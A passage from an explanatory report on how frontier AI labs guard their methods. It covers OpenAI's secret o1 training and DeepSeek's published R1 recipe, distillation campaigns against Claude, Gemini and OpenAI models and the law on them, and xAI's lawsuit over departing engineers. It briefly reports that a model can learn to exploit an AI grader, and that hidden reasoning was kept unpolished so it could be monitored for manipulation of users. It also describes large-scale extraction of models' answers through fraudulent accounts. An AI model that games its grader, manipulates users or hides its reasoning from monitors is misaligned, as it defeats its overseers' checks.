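Much of the harm fell on researchers. Albergotti notes that technology companies had recruited academics partly by promising that they could go on publishing. One person told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some scientists left DeepMind for this reason. Moving to another leading lab might not have helped, since OpenAI was no more open about its main methods.

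### Other labs, and what changed by 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told Albergotti in early 2024 that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. The two kinds of research are hard to separate, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

Meta was the exception at that time. It published its research and released the weights of its Llama models, which let others use and adapt them. But in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as its models became more powerful.

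OpenAI later became slightly more open. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman discussed whether the company had needed to abandon openness and hinted that open models were coming. In August 2025 OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone could download them and examine their architecture, but OpenAI did not release the training data or a full account of the training method.

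Dean, who had announced the 2023 rule, left Google DeepMind in August 2026 with three other prominent researchers to found a start-up called Discovery Loop, according to Fortune (2026). He said that leaving a public company would give him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab the same month.

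Fortune attributes the wider loss of staff to frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of getting shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public. The reporting does not suggest that these departures were a protest against secrecy. Neither Google nor OpenAI is known to have gone back to publishing its main methods.

### What the timing suggests about the cause

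The two firms' records give further reason to doubt that the *Alice* ruling caused the secrecy. OpenAI still published the details of GPT-3 six years after the ruling. The patent office's *Desjardins* decision made AI methods easier to patent in 2025, but no leading lab responded by publishing more about its methods.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 fits the dates much better. Google changed its rule in February 2023, and OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design in March. Dean reportedly explained Google's new policy by referring to what OpenAI had learned from Google's papers, which is direct evidence of the connection in Google's case.

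The case is less clear for OpenAI. It had withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020 and had finished GPT-4's main training before ChatGPT came out, so its managers may have planned for secrecy before then. Training costs were also rising. On the estimates above, GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, and a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on one training run has more to lose by explaining how to repeat it. ChatGPT's success probably strengthened a policy OpenAI was already moving towards.

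Patent law may still have influenced how the firms handled the methods they stopped publishing, because infringement was hard to detect, which made patents a poor substitute for secrecy.

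## OpenAI's hidden reasoning method and its rediscovery by DeepSeek

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, but kept its training method secret. Competitors still learned from the announcement that there was a method worth looking for. Just over four months later, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released models that did about as well on many of the same tests, and both described their methods. Trade secret law allows independent discovery, so OpenAI had no grounds to sue them for matching o1 in this way.

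### What o1 did differently

A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through a problem before giving its answer. Researchers had known since 2022 that models solve more problems if the user asks them to think step by step. Developers also trained models on people's written solutions, but people seldom write down their false starts or how they noticed a mistake.

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this training taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when the current one wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved about 74% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with about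 9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. In programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th.

| Subject | What OpenAI disclosed | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought | The algorithm, the scoring rules and the training problems |
| Computing | Curves showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer | The size of the model and the cost of training |
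| Reasoning | A summary with each answer, and a few complete examples | The raw reasoning behind users' own answers |
| Results | Detailed test scores | |

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the raw reasoning. It hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating users. This would work only if OpenAI did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show users the unpolished text. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison, a software developer, took the last phrase to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training models on reasoning it had paid to develop. He disliked the decision because it hid how the model had handled a prompt.

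Competitors could have used the hidden reasoning text. DeepSeek later trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model on worked answers from its own reasoning model, and another by reinforcement learning alone. The copy trained on worked answers solved 73% of the AIME problems, and the other solved 47%. Monitoring and user experience don't explain why OpenAI also withheld the training recipe. Competition is the likelier reason, as it had been with GPT-4.

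### How long the lead lasted

The first public sign of the work came in November 2023, when Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), days after the company's board had briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Made AI Breakthrough Before Ousting Of Sam Altman* relays one source's claim to Reuters that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve mathematics problems at the level of grade-school students, and that this made OpenAI's researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not verify the claim about Q*'s abilities. The Decoder noted that another source denied the board had received a letter about the discovery. That denial does not settle whether the project existed.

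In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck treats Q* as the start of o1 and concludes that OpenAI kept its advance secret for ten months before releasing the model.

| Date | Event | Days from o1's release |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2023 | News reports describe Q* | −294 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases a preview version | 0 |
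| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts a preview of its reasoning model online | 69 |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI's updated o1, which DeepSeek used for comparison | 96 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with its weights and a paper, and Moonshot releases Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
| 17 September 2025 | Nature publishes a revised version of DeepSeek's paper | 370 |

OpenAI's lead over R1 was about 14 months (424 days) counting from the reports about Q*, or a little over four months (130 days) counting from o1's release. If the lead ended with DeepSeek's preview, it lasted about 12 months from the Q* reports, or about 10 weeks from o1's release.

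The longer figures are rough, because OpenAI must have had its result before reporters heard of it, and DeepSeek must have had a working method before its preview went online. Q* was also some way from a finished product if it could solve only simple arithmetic problems. Still, OpenAI seems to have used up most of its lead before it had anything to sell. It kept the method hidden for almost ten months before outsiders knew what it could do, and for only four months afterward.

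### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that is surprisingly simple. It repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a question that has a known answer and writes 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. A program scores every attempt. For mathematics, it gives 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. For programming, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. It also rewards attempts that follow the required layout.
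3. The computer compares each attempt with the others in its group.
4. It adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

The comparison in the third step uses the formula

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all follow the layout. The average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 are correct, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. A rare success on a hard question therefore affects the model more than another success on an easy one. When all 16 attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

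DeepSeek called this group relative policy optimization. The usual alternative needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well a partly written answer will turn out. This takes a lot of computing, and the prediction is especially hard when the first model may later correct itself.

Guo and colleagues also did not use an AI grader for the reasoning tasks, because a model can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. A program that checks just the final answer is harder to exploit, but it works only for questions with checkable answers, so DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs.

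The most informative experiment was R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared at first but was frequent after step 8,000. These changes were not entirely spontaneous, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and accuracy jumped at the same point.

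R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning again, with a reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers.

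| Test (% unless stated) | R1-Zero | R1 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 mathematics | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces programming (percentile) | 80.4 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Aider code editing | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA factual recall | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1-Zero had already come close to o1 in mathematics and equalled it in science, so the later stages mainly made the model more useful in other ways. R1 remained well behind o1 on factual recall and code editing. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. On the 2025 AIME, which was too recent to be in R1's training data, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

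Labenz pointed out in *Emergency Pod* that Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day as R1. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), also describes large-scale reinforcement learning and gives an AIME score of 77.5%. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia quoted in Pandaily's *Kimi k1.5*, thought Moonshot's paper had far more detail on the engineering than DeepSeek's. With two descriptions, other developers could see which features the methods shared, and those features were more likely to matter.

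### Costs and training data in the Nature version

DeepSeek first disclosed R1's training cost in the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Training R1-Zero took 101,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H800 chips, preparing the training examples took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total comes to $294,000.

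That figure covers only the final runs. It excludes salaries, trial runs on a smaller model, failed approaches and the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It is a reasonable estimate of the computing cost of repeating the work for another company with a similar base model, but it understates what DeepSeek spent on finding the method.

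OpenAI staff reportedly suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. In the paper's supplement, it acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text deliberately. It gave the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1. If that is accurate, the web pages could have contained answers from GPT-4 but not o1's reasoning.

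DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot check directly whether it used OpenAI's examples. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* criticises the study for this lack of transparency. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested to him that the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. These attempts are stronger evidence than DeepSeek's own account because they do not depend on trusting the company.

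### How an announcement gives a secret away

An invented example shows how much a competitor can learn just from the news that something works. A company has ten ideas for training a reasoning model, and each costs $5 million to test. The company sees a 20% chance that one of them will work, which would be worth $100 million. Testing them in turn until one works or all have failed would cost an average of $45.5 million for an expected gain of $20 million, so the company shouldn't start.

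Then a rival announces that one of these ideas has worked, without saying which. The company now expects to spend $27.5 million to succeed. Even if coming second halves the value of the method to $50 million, the project is worth doing. If hints in the announcement also rule out six of the ideas, the expected cost falls to $12.5 million.

Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and the curves in it suggested that a team with disappointing early results should try more computing power before giving up. When DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, it saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. The method succeeded only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A team that did not know about o1 could reasonably have stopped after the first failures.

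DeepSeek still had to work out much of the method itself. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. It also tried having the computer search through many possible continuations, a technique that had worked for the board game Go, but language allows far more continuations than Go does. OpenAI had not disclosed whether o1 used either technique. DeepSeek published these failures along with its method, so other companies could avoid repeating them.

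The dates fit this explanation but do not prove it. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have succeeded when they did partly because strong enough base models had only just become available. DeepSeek may also have started before o1 came out. The Nature supplement describes a successful trial on a small mathematics model "prior to the launch" of o1, which could mean either that DeepSeek ran the trial before September 2024 or only that the model dates from before then. The second reading is more natural, because the stated purpose was to use a model that had never seen o1-style reasoning.

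### How much was secret to begin with

OpenAI arguably had few secrets to protect, because the main ideas were already in print. DeepSeek had published its group comparison method in a paper on mathematical reasoning in early 2024, months before o1. Other researchers had published work on step-by-step reasoning and on rewarding correct solutions. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article on the launch, notes that Anthropic was already having its models write some hidden thinking text, but that o1 took the idea much further. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models can correct errors, one of the necessary skills, before any reinforcement learning, but that developing this ability for complex tasks takes a great deal of computing.

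This objection is right about the ingredients, but the literature in mid-2024 contained the approaches that later failed at DeepSeek alongside the one that worked. Nobody had shown in public that the simple version would reach o1's level if a company spent enough on it. *Kimi k1.5* notes that earlier published work on reinforcement learning "has not produced competitive results". Buck had also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about the method. This is hearsay, but it would make sense if the idea looked obvious to people who had already seen it succeed. OpenAI's most valuable secret was probably that the method worked, and it could not sell o1 without revealing this.

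OpenAI may still have details that nobody else has found, since no outsider knows how closely its method resembles DeepSeek's. But it is no longer the only company with a reasoning model. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

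A patent might have served OpenAI better here than patents usually do for training methods. Independent discovery is no defence to infringement, and DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods, so OpenAI could have checked them for infringement. At the speed of OpenAI's fastest earlier patents, an application filed in November 2023 could have been granted by the time o1 came out. But a claim limited to OpenAI's own algorithm might not have covered DeepSeek's, and a broader one would have been open to challenge based on earlier research. A US patent also would not have stopped DeepSeek from training R1 in China, although it might have let OpenAI collect fees from American companies that adopted the same method.

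## Copying a model through its answers: the dispute over distillation

A competitor can also benefit from a secret method without rediscovering it, by asking the finished model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have complained that others copied their models this way, and in 2026 the US government took up the complaint against Chinese companies. Secrecy gives little protection against distillation, because a company that sells a model's answers has to show them to its customers.

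### How one model learns from another

Suppose a small model, the student, is bad at percentages. When a user asks for the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount, it adds 20% and answers $48. A stronger model, the teacher, explains that $40 is 80% of the original price, so one should divide by 0.8, which gives $50. The developer trains the student to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time, minimising

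loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where p₁ is the probability that the student gives to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ to the second, and so on. If the student gives the word "divide" a 5% chance of coming next, that word adds 3.0 to the loss. Once training has raised the chance to 60%, it adds only 0.5. After thousands of varied problems, the student tends to work out what a percentage refers to before calculating, even in questions that the teacher never saw.

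Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation in a 2015 Google paper. Their student model learned from the teacher model's full list of probabilities, which carries more information than the finished text. Outside customers usually get only the text, but that is often enough to train a student. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, which produced 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model.

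Buying a model's answers costs far less than producing a model that can write them. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 13 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $390,000, less than a hundredth of the reported computing cost of training GPT-4.

The student model learns behaviour and skills, such as how to lay out a proof or when to run a program and check the result. The student's developer doesn't learn how the teacher acquired those skills, and gets neither the training data nor the computers needed to go further. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

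This limit is a little less firm than it sounds, because a developer can also ask the teacher to grade the student's work or invent new tasks, and then train the student by reinforcement learning. The student could in principle become better than the teacher at some of those tasks.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation. OpenAI did not publish the evidence, and DeepSeek later denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models.

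OpenAI made a more specific accusation in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from US models automatically for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story appeared in The News, a Pakistani newspaper.

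Google published its own complaint the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model, apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it noticed the campaign as it happened and protected the model's hidden reasoning. It did not name the sender, but said it had seen similar attempts by companies and researchers all over the world, so the practice is not limited to China.

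Anthropic gave the most detailed figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
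| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Anthropic said it was highly confident it knew who was responsible. It had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is consistent with the point that a copier has to query the teacher model again whenever it improves.

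DeepSeek, the company that made distillation a political issue, accounts for less than 1% of these exchanges, but the count is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one of the later stages of training R1, so 150,000 good answers could matter a lot at that stage, although they would add almost nothing to the trillions of tokens in a base model's training text. A request to grade an answer, however, might return little more than a score.

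Anthropic alleged larger numbers in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It accused seven Chinese labs and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to a Reuters story carried by the US radio station WDEZ. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Anthropic tied more than 23 million to Moonshot. OpenAI also said in September that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

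Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse and hold the only full records. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary work. US agencies later said MiniMax had used Anthropic's coding tool for its software development, which might break Anthropic's rules without being distillation. Still, three companies have described similar attempts on their services, and it would be surprising if all three had mistaken normal customers for copiers.

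### Which laws might apply

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a company may train a language model on the answers of a rival's model. The Reuters review says flatly that distillation is not illegal. That is a fair description of the technique, which developers routinely use on their own models, but it doesn't settle whether a company may open accounts under false names to distill a rival's. The best guide available is how courts have decided similar disputes about scraping, the automated copying of websites.

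**Breach of contract** is the most direct claim. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Courts enforce such terms. In 2022 a federal judge in California held that the data company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and having contractors use fake identities. hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

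Another California judge ruled differently in 2024, in a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the scraping company Bright Data. The judge held that federal copyright law overrode X's contract claim over scraped posts, because X was trying to control material that belonged to its users. A distiller could make the same argument about a model's answers. The AI company would also have to prove that the distiller had agreed to the terms, quantify its own losses and collect damages, probably from a company in China.

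Trade secret law is hard to apply to distillation because it is unclear what secret the distiller has taken. Any customer can buy the model's answers, so they are not secret, and the distiller never obtains the model weights or training methods, which may well be secret. Studying a product through its normal outputs also looks like reverse engineering, which the law allows. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that a licence's ban on reverse engineering did not by itself make the practice improper under the state's trade secret law.

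The best precedent for an AI company is probably *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife let the public request life insurance quotes from its secret database, and a hacker working for its competitors collected more than 43 million quotes. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that taking so many could be improper even though each quote was available to anyone, and in 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation. Unlike those quotes, which reproduced part of Compulife's database, a model's answers do not reproduce its weights.

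A claim over hidden reasoning would be stronger. OpenAI and Google take steps to conceal this reasoning, which has obvious value to competitors, and the federal statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret. An AI company would have a plausible case if it could show that a rival had used false accounts to obtain the hidden reasoning, but a much weaker one against an openly registered customer who saved ordinary answers.

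Copyright gives AI companies little protection against distillation. US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about a picture made by an AI system. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in an answer to the customer who asked for it. They did this to reassure businesses that wanted to use the text, but it leaves the two companies with almost no copyright to enforce.

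**Computer misuse law** depends on what counts as unauthorised access. In the LinkedIn dispute, the federal appeals court in California held in 2022 that scraping pages open to everyone was probably not a crime under the main federal statute. A paid service that requires an account is different. The same court had ruled in 2016 that the start-up Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. A developer that returned after losing its accounts would be in a similar position to Power Ventures, though breaking the terms of use would not by itself break this law.

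Patents could in theory fill part of the gap, because a patent on a training method covers products made by that method. But a student model learns from the teacher's answers rather than through the teacher's training method, so its maker could argue that it used a different process.

### The accusers' own training data

A company that sued over distillation could expect awkward questions about its own training data, because the leading AI companies trained their models on vast amounts of other people's work, mostly without asking. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic's use of lawfully bought books for training was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle the case. The New York Times has had a lawsuit pending against OpenAI since 2023.

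Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. China's commerce ministry went further in September and accused the United States of "double standards". According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said some American companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. But DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly permits distillation, so distilling it is hardly comparable to breaking Anthropic's terms.

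The comparison with authors is harder to answer. If a model may learn from a book because learning is not copying, the same reasoning seems to protect a student model that learns from the first model's answers. An AI company can reply that its customers accepted a contract and that the student model competes with it directly. But many websites also had terms that prohibited scraping, and authors complain of competition too. Breaking a contract is still unlawful, but these parallels make it hard for American officials and companies, who often call distillation "theft", to use that word consistently.

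### The US government's response

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and help them develop defences. Kratsios also called distilled models a fragile foundation that would fail as detection improved. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he was concerned that such models could match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost and omit their security protocols. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

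US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment, Reuters' sources said.

On 8 September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation of American models. They named the three companies from Anthropic's February report along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. The Chinese commerce ministry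 called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them.

The agencies advised AI companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with each other and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Google already has defences that can make copied answers less useful for training. The Next Web objected to the agencies' advice because a company that suspects the wrong customer will give that customer worse answers without saying so. Using such defences despite that risk suggests that the companies expect little from the courts.

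A rule on computing power followed on 19 November. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres abroad. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a supplier of US chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

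That limit restricts the training of large models far more than it restricts distillation. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would need more than two years to train GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Distillation could start from an existing model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token and train it on 13 million copied answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 26 billion tokens in total. By the usual rule of thumb, this would take 6 × 40 billion × 26 billion, or about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which the same chips could finish in about six hours.

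Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because extracting abilities at scale requires advanced chips. The computing requirements give this argument only limited support. A developer needs many chips to build a base model worth improving, and reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader takes more computing than simple imitation. But the copying itself takes little computing, and it may let a company short of chips get more from those it has.

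### How much of China's progress it explains

The three US agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's claim falls between these views, saying that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models.

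None of them has published a measurement of how much the copied answers improved a model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the September disclosures, which give the number of exchanges but no estimate of how much they improved any model. A proper test would train the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the accused companies could run it.

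The dates in the agencies' list of evidence against DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a dozen models to train R1 and its base model, V3. The dozen include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither can have contributed to the version of R1 that alarmed Washington in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3 several times, so the agencies may have meant those updates. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI itself released for free.

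They had a stronger case for calling DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading, though DeepSeek had stated that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Adding the price of the answers would hardly change the figure, but it would still omit the far larger amount that American companies spent on making those answers good.

The case that distillation was decisive for R1 looks weak, because other labs reproduced much of the published method without OpenAI's examples. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute nevertheless told a House committee in April 2026, as settled fact, that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. The case is stronger for the coding and tool-use skills of later models, since Anthropic says the Chinese companies sought those abilities in millions of exchanges. Just Security, a legal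 and policy journal, concluded that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", and the evidence supports at least that much.

Better evidence may come from what happens when American companies make copying harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.ai relied on answers from American models enough that losing them helped delay its own. It still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month and hoped to finish the larger one by the end of the year.

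A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore partly protect themselves, but they can't stop distillation while another company sells answers that are nearly as good. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, called copying "an unavoidable problem" in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*.

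Moonshot's sources were more worried about losing computing power than about losing Claude's answers. They expected the time between the company's major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, and gave no comparable figure for losing Claude's answers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation is the core of the company's work, although a firm short of both would have reason to complain most about whichever it could not replace.

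## Staff who change employer: xAI against OpenAI

A frontier lab can hide a method from its customers, but the engineers who work on it know it and may leave for a competitor. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over the departure of eight engineers and executives. The judge dismissed the case twice, and xAI never got to see OpenAI's internal documents. Under her rulings, an AI firm may well have a claim against an engineer who copies its files, but it has little hope of a claim against the rival that hires the engineer unless it can show what the rival itself did.

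### What xAI said its staff had taken

Most of the accusations concerned two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture. xAI alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account and that Fraiture had copied source code and internal materials to his own device, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. A competitor could learn from such code how xAI trains and runs its models.

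xAI tried to connect the copying to OpenAI through a recruiter, Tifa Chen, who had contacted staff on the encrypted messaging app Signal. On 24 July 2025 Chen told Li that she was sending him a link, which xAI believed led to a cloud storage site. Li allegedly uploaded the code the next day. But as OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) points out, xAI alleged that he had uploaded it to his own account, not to OpenAI's link. In its formal answer to the complaint, OpenAI (2025) reproduced the recruiting emails and explained that the link led to documents about pay and benefits, in a folder to which Li could not upload anything.

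The accusations about the other six people were weaker. A senior finance executive knew how xAI ran its data centres, but xAI did not accuse him of taking any documents. OpenAI said he had first contacted the company several weeks after leaving xAI. The remaining five had simply gone to work for OpenAI.

The last version of xAI's complaint focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI had earlier denied that the presentation took place. xAI said OpenAI wanted secrets behind Grok 4, a model released in July 2025, because OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and other training done after a model's main training. The claim was surprising because OpenAI had released o1 ten months before Grok 4, though a firm can pioneer a method and then fall behind.

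### The separate case against Li

xAI had sued Li himself in August 2025, a month before it sued OpenAI. In a complaint published that month, xAI (2025) argued that further progress in generative AI depends greatly on the protection of trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the OpenAI case too, granted a temporary restraining order on 2 September. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and online accounts for a forensic search, and to list every place where he had kept xAI's confidential information.

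Lin also barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that none of its information remained on his devices or accounts. The order allowed for the possibility that Li would invoke his right against self-incrimination to refuse some of its requirements, since copying a company's files can be a crime.

OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. Li has denied wrongdoing, and xAI's case against him was still open in June 2026.

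### What the new employer must have done

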